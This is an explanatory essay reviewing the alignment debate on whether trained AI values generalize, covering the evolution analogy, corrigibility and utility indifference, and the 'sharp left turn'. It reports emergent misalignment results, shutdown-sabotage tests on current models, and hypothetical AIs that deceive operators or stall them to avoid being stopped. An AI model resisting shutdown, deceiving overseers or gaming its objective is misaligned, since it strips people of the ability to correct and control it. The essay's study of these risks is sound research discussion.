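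Millidge finds the same pattern elsewhere. Checking a proof is generally easier than discovering one. Young children know what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they can get it. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting, because a cautious system can treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, while a system trying to achieve something difficult can't avoid uncertainty so easily. Millidge adds that people write about their values constantly, so a language model learns those values with almost no extra training.

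*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, gives the example of a person who does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

Much of this is convincing as a claim about understanding. Millidge concludes that capable AI seems increasingly unlikely to fail to understand human values, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that failure. Soares wrote in 2022 that a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way, because his worry is about what a system pursues. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how developers would instill values in an agent, as opposed to a model that only judges. Millidge also concedes that a powerful system trained directly against a weaker reward model may find the cases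 the reward model gets wrong, and says that this gap in power is typical of current systems.

Judging is also easy only when the judge can see what matters. The plague is a simple case because everyone knows what a plague does. But a mechanic who can't see the crack in the axle is a worse judge of the car than an AI that can, even though judging a car is generally easier than building one.

According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the two sides differ partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. The review describes mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information, because they produce ideas, discard the ones that don't hold together and build on the rest. An AI that works like this for long enough will meet options and concepts that nobody had in mind during training.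 Its knowledge stays accurate because bad ideas fail, but according to the review there is no equally dependable test of whether something is good. Optimists usually picture people staying involved and stating their preferences as each new option appears, so the AI never has to extend its values very far alone. The review is mostly pessimistic, arguing that people probably won't be able to keep up.

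### How far do trained values spread?

Recent experiments test part of this directly. They change what a model learns about good conduct and measure how widely the change spreads. Because the model's general ability does not increase much in these experiments, they are better evidence on whether values generalize at all than on whether values survive the jump in ability that Soares predicted.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples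 asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.

Here the model's values generalized far beyond a narrow lesson, which is some evidence against the view that trained conduct is only a set of shallow patches. But the training examples fitted more than one lesson, such as "write flawed code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms its users", and the model's behavior was closer to the second. A developer who checked only its code would have missed this. The experiment with the security class suggests a remedy, because a small change in the context of the examples changed what the model learned.

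Good values do not always generalize as readily as capabilities. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to shape a model's behavior by training it on documents about well-behaved AI. The documents affected its behavior on tests close to the training material, but the effect faded as the tests moved further away. On more realistic tests, which included conversations and agentic tasks, training on documents about aligned AI gave results not substantially different from training on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI presents this as an early negative result for one model and one method.

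The company had more success with reinforcement learning that rewarded good behavior directly. Rewarding good behavior only on health topics also improved the model's behavior on tests in other domains, where it deceived less and exploited flaws in the scoring less. Models trained to show beneficial traits were also harder to push toward bad behavior with hostile prompts or harmful further training, though the researchers have not yet isolated the reason.

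## What does human evolution show about trained AI?

Agents in maze games and language models trained on flawed code are far weaker than the systems that worry MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares turn to human evolution as a case in which something like training produced general intelligence. Yudkowsky regards it as the only such case anyone has observed.

Natural selection spreads inherited traits that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the genes a creature passes on through its own children and through relatives who share them. In MIRI's analogy, natural selection is the training process, fitness is the score, humans are the trained system, and the conditions their ancestors lived in are the training situations. The failure is contraception. Sexual desire led to children as long as people had no easy way to separate the two, but once people were intelligent enough to make condoms,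 many kept the desire and avoided having children.

In item 16, Yudkowsky concludes from this that training a system very hard on an exact score does not create a goal inside the system that matches the score and still guides it in new situations. He also expects this result in AI for a theoretical reason. A search with limited resources finds some systems before others, and he thinks the first ones to score well will be pursuing something other than the score. In his view, this is enough to defeat any plan that assumes a developer can train on a simple concept and get a system that pursues exactly that concept.

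Soares argues that an ape eats because it is hungry and mates because it feels good, not for the sake of its genes, which it can't reason about. Its human descendants can reason about genes, but they still don't eat as a calculated means of reproduction. They would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate their fitness instead. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but feel no similar urge to replace their appetites with a direct desire for fitness.

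### Three conclusions from one history

The first conclusion is that a trained system's goals can differ from what it was scored on. Another is that its abilities can increase suddenly. Soares says that when humans arrived, the abilities of living things suddenly began to grow much faster, by measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

He also uses the kink to answer people who think no AI could take control of the future because some larger organization, such as a government, would already have one nearly as good. This answer also requires that one system can outpace all the others.

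According to Soares, people usually reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent process, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, or that the decisive invention was culture, which AI developers already have. His critics went into more detail than he does in his post, where he declines to argue the point and says only that refusing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it.

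### What can one example settle?

In the comments on Soares's post, Ngo repeated an objection he had already made to Yudkowsky's list. AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others. Any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences, so the human example can't show which plans use a difference well. Suppose a company proposes to inspect its system's goals every week and correct any it dislikes. Human evolution included no such inspections, so it gives no information about whether they would work. Ngo asked Soares what he thought the biggest differences were, and whether raising a child would also count as a real example of developing an intelligence.

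Yudkowsky had tried to answer such objections in advance, in item 15. He predicted that readers would find reasons why the lesson doesn't carry over to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers. He wrote that they would give great weight to cases where no general intelligence had emerged and little to the one case where it had. This is a fair warning against ignoring the human case, but Ngo was asking how to use that case.

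Soares concedes part of Ngo's point in the post itself, granting that people have a better chance than natural selection had because they can foresee difficulties and adjust their training. His pessimism then depends on whether the particular plans are any good, and evolution is little help in judging that. Some people on MIRI's side never relied much on the comparison with evolution. Fernandez, whose tweets defend the view that good goals are a small target, also wrote in them that such comparisons are useful only as illustrations and probably aren't what convinced the people who make them.

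### Breeding for friendliness

In disagreement 18 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding, where breeders look at the animals and choose which ones reproduce. He thinks people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely be both, up to the limits of present human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the program carefully, he thinks it could plausibly continue far beyond that level before breaking down.

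He accepts the basic lesson of item 16, agreeing with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximize a reward does not generally produce an AI motivated by reward. They disagree about how much a careful trainer can achieve despite this.

A footnote in Soares's post suggests how MIRI might reply. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but Soares doesn't think a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would therefore be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger once it understood fitness. Likewise, a breeder selects for behavior at the animals' present level of ability. A dog that loves its owner and a dog that has learned where the food comes from may be equally gentle, and the difference would show only if the dogs were much more intelligent.

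Christiano's version partly answers this, because his breeders keep working as ability rises and would see the difference when it first appeared. But nobody has bred an animal as clever as its breeder, so the comparison stops being informative at about the level of ability where the argument starts to matter. Christiano calls his conclusion from it much more tentative than Yudkowsky's.

### What does selection work on?

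Kosoy objected that evolution selects a creature's whole policy, meaning everything it does, including how it learns. Some AI systems instead learn a model of the world and a description of their goal, then work out a plan from the two. Such a system can test a plan against its model in any situation it can represent, so it is limited by computing power rather than by the examples it has seen. Kosoy therefore expects alignment to carry over better than it did in evolution, but not nearly well enough to solve the problem, because human values are complicated and the data about them may contain systematic errors.

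Another commenter replied that evolution produced brains, which learn different behavior from different upbringings, and never selected human decisions. Kosoy answered that the policy evolution selected includes this learning. Genes spread according to how many descendants their carriers left, and no separate score rewarded a brain for the accuracy of its picture of the world. Evolution does differ in this way from training an AI that keeps its knowledge and goals in separate parts, but the difference helps only developers who build such systems. A large language model stores its knowledge and dispositions in the same numbers, and nobody can extract its goal and read it.

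Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on LessWrong, asked whether fitness is a single quantity that selection maximizes. Biologists usually work with relative fitness, which compares a genotype, or genetic makeup, with others in the same species. Suppose carriers of genotype A leave 1.2 descendants each on average and carriers of B leave 1.5. Both groups are growing, but B will become more common than A. Dividing both numbers by 1.5 gives A a relative fitness of 0.8 and B a relative fitness of 1.

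average relative fitness = (share of A × 0.8) + (share of B × 1)

If half the population has each genotype, the average is 0.9. One generation later, B's share has risen to about 56% and the average to about 0.91, as if selection were a procedure that pushes up a score. Now suppose a mutation produces a single carrier of a new genotype, C, which leaves 3 descendants. Relative to C, A has a fitness of 0.4 and B has a fitness of 0.5. The average falls to about 0.46, although no carrier of A or B has changed.

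Sotala adds that the average can fall even without a newcomer, for instance when a genotype's success depends on how common it is. On this account, biologists define fitness differently for different purposes. A developer's score, such as the number of images a network classifies correctly, is much more definite.

One reply was that, although the standard of fitness changes, each step of selection still promotes whatever works best at that moment, much as gradient descent does. This is enough to support MIRI's main claim, which is only that selection kept favoring genes that left more copies, yet produced creatures with other aims. It does not justify Yudkowsky's description of fitness as a "very exact, very simple" score. If a shifting, relative quantity never became anyone's goal, that is weaker evidence about whether a fixed score written by developers would become an AI's goal.

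### Did evolution fail?

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, called the condom example "super bizarre", because humans are vastly more successful than other apes by any measure of fitness. There are more than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell thinks selection did make people pursue fitness, partly through habit and partly through conscious planning, as when nobles schemed to extend their bloodlines. Unwanted children often don't increase fitness, so using a condom may even increase it. He adds that some people now use modern technology to have as many children as kings once had, and that such people would eventually dominate if AI did not change everything first.

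MIRI has the stronger case on motive, because its argument is about what people want, while Cannell's is about how many descendants they have. Steven Byrnes observes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, his January 2025 review of the debate, that people who explicitly wanted reproductive fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Birth rates in most countries are also well below the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep the population steady.

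It is less clear whether the motive matters. MIRI's bar for alignment is that some people survive, and by an equivalent bar human genes are doing well. But people cannot yet do without their genes. Byrnes points out that technological change is far from over, and that future medicine might replace DNA with a more durable molecule, or people might move their minds onto computers. We cannot predict those choices from how well genes have done so far.

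Cannell's expectation that selection will eventually correct the drift has the same weakness when applied to AI. Selection keeps acting on people because they must either leave descendants or die out, but developers can keep correcting an AI system only as long as it doesn't stop them.

### Chess and the Moon

Another commenter argued that natural selection was bad at alignment simply because it never optimized for alignment. People, too, spend far more on capabilities than on alignment, so on this view neither case shows how hard alignment is.

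Bensinger, who had helped Soares write the post, answered that natural selection did not optimize for chess, biochemistry or nuclear physics either, yet humans are good at all of them. Anyone who claims that selection produces only what it optimizes for has to explain how people landed on the Moon. He argued that evolution was equally shortsighted in making creatures want the goal and in making them good at reaching it, but only the ability spread far beyond its original uses. He repeated the point in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, even though evolution selected for neither.

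The commenter accepted this as a strong version of Soares's argument, but said it shows only that alignment does not come by default, not that it is hard for people who try to achieve it. Bensinger agreed that moving resources from capabilities to alignment would greatly improve the odds, and said Soares was not claiming that people who work on alignment can never make progress.

His answer does show that in humans, abilities carried over further than motives, but the reason may be specific to biology. One commenter suggested that making primates smarter mostly took a larger cortex, the outer layer of the brain, while making them care about fitness would have meant rewiring older parts. A neural network learns its skills and its dispositions in the same structure, so neither is obviously harder to change than the other.

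A simpler explanation is that none of our distant ancestors had the concept of fitness, so selection never had a variant that wanted fitness for its own sake to favor. Soares makes the same point about the apes. Modern language models already have a concept of human values, as Millidge stressed, so it is at least possible for training to favor a model that pursues those values for their own sake.

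### A species, not an individual

Matthew Barnett objected to inferring from human success that a single AI would become dominant. He argued that humans outcompeted other animals as a large population rather than through one individual, so the history supports the prediction that a collection of AIs could eventually outmatch humanity. He could not see where the idea of one AI outcompeting everyone came from.

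Consistent with this, another comment in the thread attributes the great gains in human ability to groups. It argues that no individual human can make himself drastically more intelligent, but humanity as a whole has improved itself many times. Language let many brains work on one problem, and writing let them store knowledge outside their heads.

Soares did not reply to Barnett on the post's page. MIRI's larger argument doesn't depend on a single AI winning, though. In item 34 of his list, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Barnett's correction matters for how events would unfold, since a growing population of AIs would probably give more warning than one runaway system, but humanity could still lose to that population.

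### Pope's case against the analogy

Soares had dismissed the reply that culture explains the human jump, but it became the center of the best-known attack on the analogy, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues that other animals lose everything they have learned when they die, so only genes carry information forward. Humans, he says, pass some of what they learn to the next generation, and learning within a lifetime is enormously faster than evolution.

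He roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Brains had long been doing nearly all the learning, and culture let people pass on the results.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to draw on. They put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than dividing it among millions of small learners that they soon delete. Each new leading model also uses several times more computing power than the last. So even if developers could reuse everything that went into earlier models, Pope argues, progress would speed up far less than it did for humans.

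Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers have fuel tank problems, but they can learn nothing about them from the clowns. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the process supervising it, and never intervene.

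He also rejects the lesson MIRI draws about goals, which treats humans as a system that was trained in ancient conditions and then deployed in modern ones. He argues that each person learns from scratch, through pleasure, pain and failed predictions, in the environment they are born into. Ancient and modern people are therefore separate training runs in different environments, so comparing them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its environment changes.

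Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. He considers gathering data the riskier of the two, since it might move a system away from human-compatible values. But he expects alignment methods to keep working, and he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capabilities advances to support this. He expects no pairing of a technique with an advance to interfere catastrophically, although some techniques would need adjusting, and he suggests that researchers test pairs chosen at random. The experiment is sensible, but the advances on his list are mostly better ways to train or run the same kind of model, so they are weak evidence about the much larger change that Soares predicts.

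The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and several people wrote replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) to the rule that people shouldn't cite a case, even as an illustration, once they understand its mechanism and find it absent from AI. He wrote that this would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), called part of the essay misleading about evolutionary history and singled out its account of how animals lose what they learn. That account is too simple, since young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders.

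A reader of Pope's essay pointed to a second jump in human capabilities, long after people had culture, when those who took up farming and formed complex societies became vastly more capable than other groups. The reader argued that if culture explains the first jump, something else must explain why another came when enough people lived together, and suspected that it was something general about human intelligence.

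### Byrnes's better analogy

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, but thinks the lesson holds in another form. He asks readers to imagine a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. Ev gives them a brain that learns and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, adjusts it, leaves, and returns in 2025 to see how humans have turned out.

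| In AI development | In MIRI's analogy | In Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever or whatever shapes the system | Natural selection | Ev, the designer |
| The score | Fitness | Innate drives, such as pain and sweetness |
| The training | Selection over many generations | Learning within one lifetime |
| The trained system | Human beings | An adult |
| The new conditions | The modern world | A world that people transformed while Ev was away |

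This version accounts for Pope's point that each person learns afresh, because it compares training to a single lifetime. It also includes a designer who can think ahead, as Christiano wanted.

Ev would still be surprised to find people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games out of a curiosity she meant for exploring their own valley. Byrnes notes that many of the surprises, such as ice cream and social media, satisfy people's drives more directly than anything Ev had in mind. Her design worked well in the test even though nobody in it wanted fitness for its own sake, but the lack of that goal began to matter once people could remake their surroundings.

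This is also Byrnes's answer to Pope on culture. Pope explains how people pass ideas on, but not how they sort the good ones from the bad, as the mathematicians in Byrnes's locked building do. That sorting continued after the first culture, and Byrnes expects future AI to do it by itself. He is confident that Ev would be even more surprised if she went away for another 100,000 years.

An obvious objection is that Ev was careless and that programmers could foresee more. Byrnes hopes so, but he expects some of them to be careless too, and he thinks it is hard to predict what a system will choose when its options include things nobody has invented. He takes more seriously the objection that Ev was away for 100,000 years and never supervised anyone, while developers can watch their systems at work. He grants that this "really changes the mental image", but he doubts that people will be able to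 keep up.

The story of Ev adds no new evidence, because everything in it comes from the same human history. Its advantage is that it gives the developer the right role.

### Which conclusions survive?

The replies leave open the possibility that a trained system's goals will differ from what it was scored on. Christiano and Byrnes both accept it, and Pope's argument is about whether the same causes are at work in AI. But human evolution doesn't show how often this will happen. It is a single case, in which nobody was checking humans' goals and humans had no concept of what selection favored. Developers can change both conditions, so evolution is much stronger evidence against training a system and hoping for the best than against any careful plan.

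Human evolution gives weaker support to the claim that abilities jump. Bensinger is right that people acquired skills that nothing had selected for. But Pope gives a good reason why human abilities grew so fast, and that reason mostly does not apply to AI training. Anyone who expects a jump in AI therefore needs evidence from AI systems.

Barnett's objection refutes the claim that one system can outpace all others, because the winner in human evolution was a population whose members learned from one another.

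## Why would training an AI to accept shutdown stop working?

Human evolution is at most evidence that training can leave a system with the wrong goal. Soares also claims, more strongly, that a large rise in ability turns a system against safeguards its developers have already trained into it. Such a safeguard may have worked in every test, but it fails later because the system has become better at reasoning.

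### OpenMind

Soares illustrates this with OpenMind, an invented company that trains its AI to let characters marked as operators remove it from video games. Simple training also gets the AI to pursue an objective that OpenMind describes in English. To keep the AI's impact low, the company trains it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains the AI on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and the AI learns those answers as easily as any others.

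Then the system's abilities begin to work far outside its training. OpenMind had corrected the system's tendency to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and Soares expects that correction to carry over well. But he expects that its training to accept shutdown will stop working. The system starts trying to avoid being switched off, and deceives its operators where that is useful. The limits on its impact also fail. It can presumably still answer the moral questions, but Soares never thought answering them was the hard part.

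Wishful thinking and stopping on command both get in the way of almost any goal, so a system that plans better has reason to get rid of both. The system's growing ability therefore reinforces OpenMind's training against wishful thinking but works against its training to accept shutdown.

The training could stop working even if the system keeps the trained habit. Suppose it always stops when an operator says "stop." An early version can't predict when that will happen. A later version can predict that an operator will say it this afternoon, and can keep the operator busy until evening so that it never receives the command it would have obeyed.

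This argument assumes that the system's planning serves some goal other than letting people stop it. If the system's goal were to keep its operators in control, better planning would help preserve its habit of accepting shutdown. So MIRI has to explain why developers can't simply give the system that goal.

### Two strawberries and nothing else

Soares thinks his claim also underlies the problems of pointing a capable system at an objective and making it corrigible. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem tests both by requiring an AI to put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate and then do nothing else. Doing nothing else is hard because a system that cares about the match has a reason to keep measuring the strawberries and to stop anyone from clearing the plate.

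A commenter under Soares's post proposed a more ordinary test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. A defender of the post replied that this is much easier because the robot can be far less intelligent, people can easily understand and check the task, and a person could even steer the robot by remote control. The defender also said that "nothing else" doesn't forbid using materials, so people could fill a room or a football stadium with supplies, as long as the AI did not steer events outside it.

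Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, thought the strawberry problem was misleading and possibly harder than the problem people need to solve. He argued that an AI that cared about human life would probably fail it, since it would have to stand by while 1.8 people die every second. He also found the goal unnatural. Raising a child whose main value was copying one strawberry would be very hard, and he expected training to form an AI's values in a similar way to a child's. He suggested thinking about AIs that care about dogs, because some people care about dogs, which shows that at least one process can produce such minds.

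Part of Turner's case supports Soares. Turner expects that an AI trained to bring one puppy into the world would use the same planning to bring another, and would notice that it had to survive to do so. He therefore agrees that trained systems won't naturally stop after one task, but he doesn't think they have to. MIRI would count it as success if some people survived, and an AI that cared enough about people could achieve that without ever stopping. But developers would then have to get its values right, which Yudkowsky considers the harder of the two available approaches.

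### Items 23 and 24

Yudkowsky describes two approaches in item 24. Developers could build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and let it run the future without accepting any human attempt to stop it. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach on a first try. Developers could instead build a corrigible system, which doesn't share people's values exactly but lets them correct it. He considers this less hopeless but still unworkable. He also warns against blurring the two, since people can then defend each approach by assuming that the other has worked. Someone who hears that values are too complicated may answer that operators can correct the mistakes, and then, on hearing that a capable system will resist correction, answer that a system with good values wouldn't need it.

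In item 23, he calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning," which chooses actions by how well they are expected to achieve the system's goals. He again uses the example of a machine that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. He adds that a system may find many arguments against accepting correction only once it is highly intelligent, so tests on weaker systems would miss them.

Item 24 compares training a system to be corrigible with teaching it a false sum. Suppose a system has learned the general rules of arithmetic from many problems, and its trainers now want it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. They can probably get that answer to that question. But if somebody asks for half of 555, or for 223 + 222, the rules and the exception give conflicting results. The better the system is at arithmetic, the more often it runs into the conflict. Yudkowsky expects trained corrigibility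 to break in the same way on problems far from those the system was trained on.

Yudkowsky has to justify comparing acceptance of shutdown to belief in a false sum, because the sum is an error and accepting shutdown is not. By MIRI's own account, training leaves a system's goal open, so wanting to defer to operators should be as possible as wanting coffee. He also has to show that deference can't be combined neatly with a goal about the world, and that future systems will choose their actions mainly by outcomes. Several of DeepMind's respondents thought developers could avoid building systems that choose this way.

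### What MIRI's failed search established

Item 23 supports that further claim by saying that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to bring the shutdown about. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes the attempt. The goal was an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. The paper assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected score.

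An example with invented numbers shows why this is awkward. An agent will earn 10 points for finishing its job, but there is an even chance that its operators will press the shutdown button first. The agent would lose 1 point for the effort of disabling the button. The developers must decide how many points to award for stopping on command.

| Points for stopping on command | Expected score if the agent leaves the button alone | If it disables the button | If it presses the button itself |
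|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |

The agent disables the button if the award is 4 points and presses the button itself if the award is 20. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its operators would press it. An award equal to the value of the job removes both motives. A slightly lower award, such as 9, also works, but the easier it is to disable the button, the closer the award must be to the job's value. That value keeps changing, though. For example, if the agent won the lottery, it would suddenly have more to lose by stopping.

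One possible fix is to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. The paper rejects this because the agent would then look for a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. It compares the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

A better idea, which came from Stuart Armstrong, another of the paper's authors, is to keep adjusting the award so that the agent always expects the same score either way:

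points after a press = shutdown points + (normal points expected without a press − shutdown points expected after a press)

This method, utility indifference, gives the agent no reason to sacrifice value just to change the chance of a button press. But it has two faults, the first being that the agent has no reason to make shutdown safe. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and adding a function that stops the machines on command would lower the value of the job from 10 points to 9.9. A shutdown in which the machines keep running earns −1,000 shutdown points, and a clean one earns 0. With the stop function, the agent gets 0 + (9.9 − 0) = 9.9 points after a press. Without it, the agent gets −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10. The agent therefore leaves out the stop function, however dangerous the machines are, because the adjustment cancels the penalty.

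The other fault is that the agent would arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score rises to 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

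Soares and colleagues conclude that no known solution meets all five requirements, though they do not prove that none exists. They think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem looks harder to them. They also suggest a solution may have to abandon maximizing expected scores. Arbital's *Utility indifference* later described a version of the problem as open, and Nayebi (2026) still starts from the five requirements.

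According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, the paper's results follow directly from maximizing expected utility and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown. The results are therefore hard to dispute for agents that maximize expected utility, but they don't establish whether a trained neural network will be such an agent. They would apply to OpenMind's system only if it became one.

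Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in disagreement 11 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, saying the failure is not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He argues that society has put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard the problem is, and that it may well be very hard.

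He is right that a small group's failure proves little. But the paper also identifies a conflict between pursuing a goal exactly as before and sacrificing whatever is necessary to remain stoppable. A developer can still accept an agent that gives up some performance to stay under control, and the paper raises the question of how much sacrifice would be reasonable. The 2015 results don't justify Item 23's leap from an unsolved problem about one kind of agent to a prediction about powerful AI in general.

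### Could corrigibility hold itself in place?

One commenter under Soares's post argued that corrigibility is not a goal, and that operators can use a mostly corrigible system's corrigibility to make it more corrigible. For instance, they might ask the system to point out any habit that would make it resist correction. A system that accepts correction would help them remove the habit, and would then be easier to correct.

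The defender who had compared human values to a teacup accepted part of this, and compared corrigibility to an empty swimming pool on top of a mountain. The pool is much easier to hit than the teacup. A system that lands in it tends to stay there and roll toward the deep end, but one that misses slides all the way down the mountain. The defender added that explosives line the pool and go off as the system becomes more capable. On this view, corrigibility is stable at a fixed level of ability but fails when ability grows.

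Another commenter suggested that training itself might work against accepting shutdown. Training could select systems that keep pursuing the same end when something weaker interferes, as the game-playing program AlphaZero wins at Go despite an opponent's efforts to disrupt its strategy. Such a system can treat operators pressing a shutdown button as one more disruption. This is a real risk where training rewards only finishing the task. Developers can also reward stopping when an operator asks, so the outcome depends on whether the system learns to treat operators differently from obstacles, and whether it still does so when it is much more capable.

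### Shutdown tests on current models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports tests in which several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some of them despite an explicit instruction to leave it alone. The frequency varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

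Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions, because it disappeared in DeepMind's tests once the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. The paper does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. A commenter objected that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them, but had given more weight to a clear order. Developers can't write an order against every harmful act that might help with some task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that resisting one shutdown to finish one job is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the tests gave no additional evidence of that tendency. The commenter thought the same reasoning, applied more widely, would be enough to produce it.

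Another possible explanation is that models imitate people. Fortune (2026) covered University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, perhaps because they had learned from human writing how people protect one another.

The argument in item 23 does not require a survival instinct. A model that resists shutdown because it has problems left to solve is behaving like Yudkowsky's coffee machine, so explaining the resistance by unfinished tasks is closer to his argument than the word "self-preservation" suggests. Still, clear instructions greatly reduced the resistance, so training can make present models put an operator's order ahead of a task. Soares would not take much comfort from this, because OpenMind had the same success before its system's abilities jumped.

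## What exactly is the sharp left turn, and what would count against it?

Soares discounts any success that comes before the turn, so it matters what he thinks happens at the turn and how anyone could find out if he is wrong.

### What the phrase meant in 2022

Soares guesses that some team will eventually get an AI that works so well outside its training that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects it to master them well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own, probably without having been trained on the most impressive things it does. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

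By "sharp left turn", Soares means an AI reaching "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't. He says in a footnote that a system could take the turn through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, but that this isn't what he means. Humans far outdo other animals even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds to improve themselves that way.

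By that definition, the turn is a level of ability, which a system could take a week or ten years to reach. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment researchers, also does not include speed. But Soares writes that capabilities "leap forward" and that alignment fails "in the same stroke", and people naturally took "sharp" to mean sudden. In December 2022 a LessWrong user asked for a clearer definition, unsure whether the term also covered a very fast rise in ability and a sudden betrayal.

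In item 15 of his list, Yudkowsky does argue that fast capability gains seem likely and may break, all at once, many of the conditions that alignment depended on. Suppose a company relies on three conditions: people can follow its system's reasoning, the system can't tell a test from real use, and a second AI of similar strength can catch its mistakes. If the system improves slowly, one condition may fail and the company may notice and repair it while the other two still hold. If all three fail in the same month, the company has no safeguard left to reveal the failure.

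Item 15 measures speed relative to the process that would have to make the corrections. Its example is human technology, which took thousands of years to develop but appeared in a single burst by the standards of natural selection. An AI's capabilities could likewise grow over months and still do so too quickly, if its developers need a year to find and fix each fault.

### A jump, a fast climb or a new source of ability

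People who argue about the turn often have different events in mind. Suppose a company retrains its system every Monday to correct the previous week's mistakes.

| Reading | What happens to the system | What happens to the Monday corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A jump | It goes from mediocre to better than any expert between two Mondays | The company never corrects it at the levels in between |
| A fast climb | It covers the same distance in a few months, a little each week | The company corrects it at every level, but has little time at each |
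| A new source of ability | It learns mostly from its own notes, experiments and reflection during the week | The corrections affect a shrinking share of what it learns |

The argument that training doesn't settle a system's goals requires none of these. A system that learned to please the mechanic instead of reporting the car's condition has the wrong goal no matter how slowly it improves. Item 15 requires gains that outpace correction, so fast improvement may be enough. Soares's picture of one team's system threatening the world by itself requires a jump, or at least improvement so fast that no rival has anything comparable.

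In his July post on research plans, Soares says he expects many of an AI system's gains in ability to come from sources other than training, much as modern people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks and not to their genes. He is answering people who would keep training the system as it improves. They might say that every correction teaches the system a little about how to succeed and a little about what its developers want, so that skill and good conduct grow together. Soares replies that this assumes all the gains come from training. In his view, an intelligent system's abilities can snowball without its alignment improving.

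In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes reserves the term for the point at which AI begins open-ended learning on its own. He thought this had not yet started when he wrote and need not happen overnight. If he is right, a developer could see steady progress from larger training runs for years and learn little about when the change would come.

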